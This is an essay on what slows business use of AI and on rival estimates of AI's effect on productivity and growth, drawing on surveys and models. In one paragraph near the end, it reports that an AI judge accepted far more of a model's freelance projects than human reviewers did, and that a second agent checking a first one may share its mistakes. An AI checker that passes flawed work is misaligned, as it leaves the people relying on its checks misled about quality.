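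### From legal worries to missing skills and data

Cette and colleagues also sorted the reported obstacles into three groups and compared 2025 with the average of the earlier surveys.

| Obstacle | 2021–2024 average | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal, ethical and privacy concerns | −0.16 | +0.07 |
| Cost | −0.11 | +0.02 |
| Lack of data or expertise, incompatibility, or no use for AI | +0.03 | −0.27 |

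In the earlier years, AI use was lower where more firms worried about law, privacy or cost. By 2025 those links had disappeared, and only the third group was still associated with low use. The three positive coefficients are too small to distinguish from zero.

One explanation is that firms at first hesitated over an unfamiliar technology and later struggled to make it work in practice. Cette and colleagues add that AI companies may have weakened the link with cost by selling their products at a loss to gain customers.

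But more firms reported legal worries in 2025 than in 2021, and the same is true of most other obstacles. Firms may now be learning about the law because they are seriously planning to use AI, so widespread legal worries in an industry would no longer mean that its firms are ignoring AI.

The third group is also too broad to show that data in particular became a bigger problem. When Cette and colleagues separated its four parts, they could not detect an effect of any single part, because industries that report one usually report the others. The coefficient for poor data was −0.02, compared with −0.07 for lack of expertise. The evidence for the change also comes from a single year, in which Eurostat added an eighth technology to its list.

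### Why Americans use AI more at work

If European law greatly slowed ordinary business use of AI, Americans should use it much more at work than Europeans in similar jobs. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed workers in the United States and six European countries. In early 2026, 43% of the Americans used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 32% of the Europeans. The Americans used it for 5.2% of all working hours, roughly double the share in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than triple the share in Germany, France and Italy.

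Some of this gap exists because Americans and Europeans have different jobs. Suppose 60% of office workers and 20% of cooks use AI in both the United States and Europe. If half of American workers are in offices but only 30% of European workers are, and the rest are cooks, then 40% of American workers and 32% of European workers use AI. Using this kind of calculation, Bick and colleagues attribute 55% of the average gap to differences in occupation, industry, firm size, education, age and sex. These differences account for the whole gap with Sweden and none of the gap with Britain.

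Management seems to explain much of the rest. In Britain in 2023, 2% of the worst-managed tenth of firms used AI, against 20% of the best-managed tenth. Across the seven countries, workers were much more likely to use AI if their employer encouraged it. Among workers who had received neither training nor AI tools, 47% of those who were encouraged used AI, compared with 10% of those who were not. Bick and colleagues find that encouragement, together with differences in jobs and workers, accounts for nearly all of the gap between Europe and America.

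However, encouragement may not be the underlying cause. Employers are more likely to encourage AI where it is useful or where their staff already use it. A firm that fears a fine under privacy law may also avoid encouraging AI, in which case the calculation would count an effect of the law as an effect of management.

Demirer (2026), in *Discussion of “Mind the Gap”*, gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. After the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect, European firms' use of computing fell by 20% relative to American firms, and AI depends heavily on the same cloud services.

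Two facts suggest that law is still not the main cause of the gap. The GDPR covers Sweden too, yet Swedish workers use AI about as much as Americans would in the same jobs. Europeans also use AI less outside work, where an employer's encouragement or fear of fines matters little. Demirer reports that 61% of Americans use generative AI outside work, compared with 43% to 55% in the European countries. Prices can't explain this difference either, since the basic versions are free everywhere and a ChatGPT subscription costs about the same.

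### From stated reasons to future obstacles

A firm that blames the law for keeping it from using AI might still not use it if the law were clearer. Of the European firms that had considered AI, 70.3% cited a lack of expertise and 53.6% cited the law, so at least 24% cited both. At most 30% cited the law but not expertise, which is about 3% of all firms. If firms without the expertise would stay out anyway, clearer law alone would bring in at most that 3%, plus any firms it persuaded that had never considered AI.

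This effect is small, but it covers only whether firms use AI at all. A hospital that uses AI to transcribe notes counts as a user even if the law forbids it from letting AI prescribe drugs. Surveys of non-users miss such limits on what firms use AI for, and regulation may well matter more there than in whether firms use AI at all.

Firms also discover obstacles by trying to use AI. Medium-sized firms in Denmark, Germany and Finland cite a lack of expertise more than those anywhere else in the EU, although Denmark and Finland have the highest rates of AI use. Finnish firms also complain most about missing data and incompatible systems. This is probably because more of them have got far enough with AI to discover problems with their data, since Finland is unlikely to have worse data than Romania.

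The reasons firms give for adopting AI do not reliably predict what follows. *AI Expectations and Outcomes* (2026), a working paper from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, compared the motives of early adopters in a 2019 survey with later results in their industries. The two did not consistently match, according to TechInformed.

Firms have become better at predicting how much they will use AI in the near future. In late 2023, their forecasts for the next six months were much too high. At the end of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. The totals could match even if many individual firms were wrong, because firms that adopted AI unexpectedly would cancel out those that dropped their plans.

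Six months is too short to show how firms would respond to much more capable AI, and even the recent answers are becoming outdated. In Germany, the share of firms using AI rose from 26% in 2025 to 37% in 2026, according to Destatis' *Enterprises using artificial intelligence (AI) technologies, by employment size class*. The firms that gave Eurostat their reasons in early 2025 were judging tools that needed a lot of expert help. An agent that could connect itself to a firm's systems would make a lack of expertise less of an obstacle, but it would not resolve unclear liability, which would worry firms more once AI was making decisions instead of drafting emails.

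## Estimates of how much the brakes could cost

Published estimates of how much AI will add to economic growth vary widely. Haskel and Corrado cite forecasts for the next decade that range from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth a year. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) also lists models in which AI adds 18 or even 30 points. The estimates differ mainly because economists make different assumptions about how much work AI will take over and how soon, and those assumptions depend on how much regulation, training data and task complexity slow it down.

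### Acemoglu's four numbers

One of the lowest estimates comes from Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). It uses a rule called Hulten's theorem. If a new technology makes some tasks cheaper, total factor productivity rises by those tasks' share of GDP multiplied by the average saving on them. For example, if tasks worth 10% of GDP become 20% cheaper, productivity rises by 2%.

Acemoglu takes his inputs, listed by Cunningham, from earlier research. Tasks that AI could affect make up 19.9% of the economy. A study of computer vision found that AI would pay for itself in only 23% of such tasks, so Acemoglu expects firms to use it within ten years for tasks that make up 4.6% of the economy (0.199 × 0.23). In those tasks, AI cuts labour costs by 27%, the average of a 14% gain in customer support and a 40% gain in professional writing. Labour makes up 57% of the tasks' cost, so their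 total cost falls by about 15%. Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

Acemoglu then lowers the ten-year gain to less than 0.53%, because the 27% saving comes from tasks that are easy for AI to learn. This removes about a quarter of the gain, which would be right if, for instance, a third of the tasks were hard and AI saved only a quarter as much on them as on the easy ones.

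Hulten's theorem is accurate only for small changes. Even if AI did every task in the economy for free, Acemoglu's formula would give 100% × 100% × 100% × 57%, a gain of 57%. Spread over ten years, that is 4.6% a year, so no choice of inputs could make this method predict explosive growth. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* adds that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but leaves out the most important ones. Faster scientific research is probably the largest omission.

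### The same formula with other inputs

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use Acemoglu's formula but reach a result almost ten times as large.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy that AI could affect | 19.9% | 60% |
| Share of that worth automating within ten years | 23% | 50% |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 57% | 57% |
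| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

The first row accounts for about half of the difference, measured in logarithms, and has the weakest evidence. The 60% comes from a study that rated the abilities each job needs, while the 19.9% comes from one that rated tasks. The 60% is also a share of tasks, which Aghion and Bunel assume is similar to the share of GDP. With Acemoglu's 19.9% and their own values for the other inputs, their estimate would have been 0.23 points a year.

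Their change to the second row is easier to defend. The 23% reflects what AI cost at the time of the computer vision study, and keeping it for ten years assumes AI won't get cheaper over that period. Aghion and Bunel instead assume costs fall by 22% a year, which makes about half of the tasks worth automating after a decade. If costs halved every year, the share would be about 80%. For the third row, they include an experiment in which programmers gained 56%, which Acemoglu had left out because the task was too narrow.

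Aghion and Bunel estimate that AI will raise annual productivity growth by 0.07 points with the lowest inputs they consider plausible, and by 1.24 with the highest. They also estimate the gain by assuming that AI will raise productivity growth as much as an earlier technology did. Matching electricity's effect in Europe in the 1920s would add 1.3 points a year, and matching that of computers in the United States around 2000 would add 0.8. Electricity took about 30 years to raise productivity, so they expect AI to do so soon, 30 years after machine learning became prominent in the 1990s. But if the 30 years start with ChatGPT in 2022, the gains would not arrive until about 2052.

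Other economists have used similar methods. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected impact of generative AI on future productivity growth* also builds on Acemoglu's formula but assumes that AI affects more jobs. According to Cunningham, it predicts a gain of 1.5% by 2035, or 0.15 points a year, because only about half of workers in the model use AI by then. *Miracle or Myth*, a 2024 study for the OECD by Filippucci, Gal and Schief, estimates 0.25 to 0.6 points a year, based partly on future adoption rates. *AI Economics* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated 0.7 to 1.8 points from data on how people use Claude. Because people chose which work to give to Claude, it may save more time on that work than on other work.

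### Growth that speeds itself up

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, AI automates research as well as production. Higher output pays for more research, which improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, raising output again. Weak links slow this cycle.

Jones and Tonetti set the speed of the cycle using the history of automation they had obtained from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. By its estimates, machines in American private business took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year and did 81% of all tasks by 2023.

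Jones and Tonetti combined these estimates with official figures for output and income to calculate how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. The difference is at least 3.6 percentage points a year in private business and 9.5 in the computer industry. They also calculated that if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, productivity growth since then would have been at least 87% lower.

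If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the difference falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the queries many times to find the margin of error, but their March 2026 draft does not give one.

The draft contains two main simulations. One assumes that AI continues past patterns, and the other assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry.

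| | AI continues past patterns | Everything automates like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in 2020 | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
| Income per person in 2060 | 13% above the old trend | Infinite by about then |

"Infinite" income means that growth in the equations speeds up without limit, which no real economy could do. Reaching it also requires that machines eventually do every essential task. The fast simulation is already wrong about its first few years, since American incomes have grown much more slowly than 4.2% a year since 2020. If machines began to improve at the simulated pace only in 2026, income would become infinite around 2066.

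In the slow simulation, growth is almost the same for 75 years whether people always keep 3% of the tasks or machines eventually do them all. Growth figures could therefore show no sign of a permanent ceiling until about 2100.

### How close the slow case is to the fast one

Whether growth eventually explodes depends on the strength of the cycle between output, research and automation, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ. If Φ is above 1, each round of the cycle is stronger than the last, and growth explodes unless some tasks always need people. If Φ is below 1, growth settles at a steady rate, which for a population growing by 1% a year is:

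long-run growth = Φ × 1% / (1 − Φ)

The draft gives Φ as 2.06 in the fast case and 0.95 in the slow case. A Φ of 0.95 implies growth of 19% a year in the very long run, so the economy is eventually transformed even in the slow case. But growth is very sensitive to Φ, and a value of 0.90 would give only 9% a year.

Growth may eventually explode even in the slow case. Jones and Tonetti use 36% as the long-run share of income that goes to machines, but the formula and inputs in their draft give 41%. With that share, Φ is about 1.13, which is above the threshold for explosive growth. By their rule of thumb for the timing, the explosion would take more than 350 years, so the correction hardly affects their forecast for this century.

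The results have changed between versions. Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future AI* summarises a February 2026 talk in which Jones and Tonetti attributed about half of past growth to automation and expected explosive growth after a delay of about 75 years. In the fast simulation, growth reached 9.6% in the March draft and 13.0% in Jones's May 2026 slides.

Jones has also published a simpler estimate with no such cycle. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports that replacing all cognitive labour, counted as half of all inputs, would raise GDP by 19%. The formula for unlimited automation gives this figure if the elasticity of substitution is 0.2. GDP would rise by 35% with the March draft's elasticity of 0.3, and would double with 0.5. An elasticity of 0.2 is lower than most published estimates, though those measure something slightly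 different.

### Disagreement about the last tasks

On the blog Bayesian Investor, Peter McCluskey argues that the slow growth in these simulations comes from assuming that the last human tasks take decades to automate. McCluskey expects robots that can do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Once machines do every essential task, the elasticity between human and automated tasks no longer matters. McCluskey also points out that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to reflect AI that can learn many different tasks.

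This forecast requires automation to speed up sharply. If people still did 19% of tasks in 2023 and do only 1% in 2030, machines must take over about 34% of the remaining tasks each year, compared with 1.7% a year since 1950 and 4.2% even in the computer industry. AI has recently improved very quickly at office work, but training data for robots is scarce, so 2030 looks too early for physical work. McCluskey accepts that other weak links, such as energy, will remain. For 30% growth, energy supply would have to grow about as fast, or firms would have to use energy much more efficiently.

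Coey instead objects that the model treats all ideas alike. It has no separate cycle in which AI improves AI, and no digital workers that a company could copy in large numbers. It also assumes that research will keep getting harder at the same rate, although AI could help scientists combine old ideas and choose better experiments.

Jones and Tonetti's formulas give a rough idea of how much this last assumption matters. In their model, each time the stock of ideas doubles, it takes eight times as much research to keep ideas growing at the same rate. If AI reduced this to four times, Φ would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, and growth would explode in a little over a century. If AI reduced it to twice, the explosion would take about 27 years. These times are probably too short, because the same formulas give 23 years for the fast case, while the full simulation gives about 40.

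Jones's slides contain part of a reply, using driverless cars as an example of how long the last weak links can take. Cars drove themselves across the desert in a US government competition more than 20 years ago, in 2005. Jones still expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. So Jones disagrees with the critics more about timing than about the final size of the effect.

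### The odds of explosive growth

In a 2021 report, Tom Davidson put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 30%. Such growth would require AI to automate so much work, including research, that higher output pays for more AI workers, which then raise output further. Erdil and Besiroglu concluded in 2023 that the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century were about even. Their estimate covers both steps, so if automation had a 70% chance, for example, explosive growth would have to follow it about 71% of the time.

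Both figures are personal judgements, informed by models but not calculated from them. They are several years old, and AI has improved a great deal since. That progress makes automation this century more likely, but it is weaker evidence about whether laws or energy shortages will stand in the way, and either could still prevent explosive growth.

Models that predict very fast growth usually assume that the brakes are weak. Cunningham reports that growth reaches about 18% a year in a model by Korinek and Suh if AI automates all work within 20 years. GATE, a model that Erdil and others built at Epoch AI, predicts 30% growth by 2035. It also implies that the world should have invested about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, many times what companies spent. Erdil does not expect 30% growth in the United States over the next ten years, partly because the model could be wrong.

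Surveys of experts point to slower change. In late 2025, the median expert on a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030. Bick and colleagues found that Americans used it for 5.2% of working hours in early 2026, so use would have to more than triple in about four years. Even with adoption that fast, people would still do most work without AI.

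The wording of a question can change such forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two answers should be much closer. Both questions were about what machines could do, so the forecasts leave out any delay before firms use them.

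### Which brakes the estimates include

All these estimates account for task complexity in some way, because each depends on a figure for how much work AI can do. Acemoglu's discount for hard tasks is the clearest example. Hardly any of the estimates treat data separately. Missing data may lower the share of tasks worth automating, because collecting and cleaning records is part of the cost of using AI, but the formula can't be used to measure this effect.

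Nearly all of these estimates leave out the effect of law. The exception is a 2025 International Monetary Fund study, quoted by Cunningham, in which Misch and colleagues expect AI to raise Europe's productivity by about 1% over five years. Licensing, AI safety and privacy rules together could reduce this gain by more than 30% if they halved the share of the work they cover that AI could affect. For a 30% loss, the rules would have to cover work that produces at least 60% of the gain, and licensed jobs alone produce far less. Nobody has measured whether the rules do halve that share.

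Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation already includes every brake indirectly, because it is based on the pace of past automation, which was held back by licensing laws, poor records and firms that were slow to reorganise. Subtracting a further loss for regulation would count the same obstacle twice, unless the law becomes stricter. The fast simulation understates the effect of licensing, because it assumes that hospitals and building sites will automate as fast as an industry that needs few licences.

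### A legal limit compared with a ten-year delay

The task model can show how a lasting law compares with a delay. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and grows only through AI. AI takes over 2% of all tasks each year for 30 years, until people do 40% of them. Automated tasks become nearly free, the elasticity is 0.5, and the freed workers can't move to other tasks. Output then rises to 250 units a year, growing by an average of 3.1% a year.

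Now suppose the law reserves a further tenth of all tasks for people, spread evenly over the work that AI learns to do. People are then left with half of the tasks, and output rises only to 200. Suppose instead that there is no such law, but poor data or the complexity of the work delays everything by ten years.

| | No extra brake | Legal limit | Ten-year delay | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output in year 10 | 125 | 120 | 100 | 100 |
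| Output in year 20 | 167 | 150 | 125 | 120 |
| Output in year 30 | 250 | 200 | 167 | 150 |
| Output in year 40 | 250 | 200 | 250 | 200 |
| Total loss over 50 years | 0 | 1,420 | 1,500 | 2,420 |

The delay causes the larger loss at first. The total loss from the law overtakes the delay's only in about year 52, and then keeps growing by 50 units a year. If freed workers and capital could move to other tasks, both losses would be much larger, but the law's would still take about 47 years to overtake the delay's. People who care more about the near future than the distant one therefore have more reason to worry about a delay of this length than about a legal limit of this size.

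A further tenth of all tasks is a lot for the law to reserve. If licensing reserves roughly 5% of the work, output would reach 222 instead of 250. This calculation leaves out the delays that a single sign-off can cause in work that the law does not reserve.

With both brakes, the total loss is 2,420 units, about 500 less than the two separate losses added together, because for ten years AI can't do the reserved tasks anyway and the law adds no loss. The combined loss is also smaller than the sum in other cases where two brakes hold back the same work. Suppose the law blocks AI from 20% of tasks, poor data blocks it from 20%, and AI can do everything else. If both block the same tasks, people keep 20% of all tasks and output would rise fivefold, but removing only one of the obstacles would achieve nothing. If the two are unrelated, people keep 36% and output would rise 2.8-fold. If they never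 affect the same task, people keep 40% and output would rise 2.5-fold.

The three brakes are likely to overlap. In medicine, for instance, the law is strict, patients' records are private and unusual cases are hard to diagnose. Where brakes overlap, adding up a separate loss for each will overstate the total, and removing only one will bring a smaller gain than expected.

### Whether AI can loosen its own brakes

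AI can already do much of the paperwork that the law requires. By the European Commission's highest estimate, meeting the AI Act's high-risk rules costs about €81 per loan application for a lender with 500 applications. If AI did 90% of that work, the cost would fall to about €8. A small firm might then use AI for work it would otherwise have kept doing by hand.

Making applications cheaper to prepare could also overwhelm the people who review them. Suppose a regulator receives 100 applications a year and can review all of them. If AI helps companies submit 200 and the regulator review 150, approvals rise by half, but the queue grows by 50 a year. Good paperwork also can't get AI a licence or shorten a drug trial.

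AI can more easily relieve a shortage of data. It can write practice tasks, search a firm's records and correct some of their errors. Agents also record each step they take, so a firm that uses them will have more training data every year. But they can't record outcomes that never happened, such as whether a rejected borrower would have repaid. Privacy rules may also prevent a firm from keeping the records or training a model on them.

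When AI checks its own work, the checker may make the same mistakes. Suppose an agent gets 10% of insurance claims wrong and a second agent catches 80% of the errors, leaving 2% of the claims wrong. But if half of the errors come from a misreading of the policy that both agents share, the second agent misses all of those. Even if it still catches 80% of the rest, 6% of the claims stay wrong. The Center for AI Safety's AI judge accepted almost three times as many of GPT-5.5's freelance projects as people did, which suggests that this danger is real. Independent tests, like the million checks that let AI agents correct their own work on Bun, help much more.

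Better AI should therefore shorten delays from data and complexity more reliably than it removes legal limits. In the scenario above, halving the ten-year delay would save 750 units of output. The law would still reserve a tenth of the tasks for humans, and the resulting loss of output would begin five years earlier.
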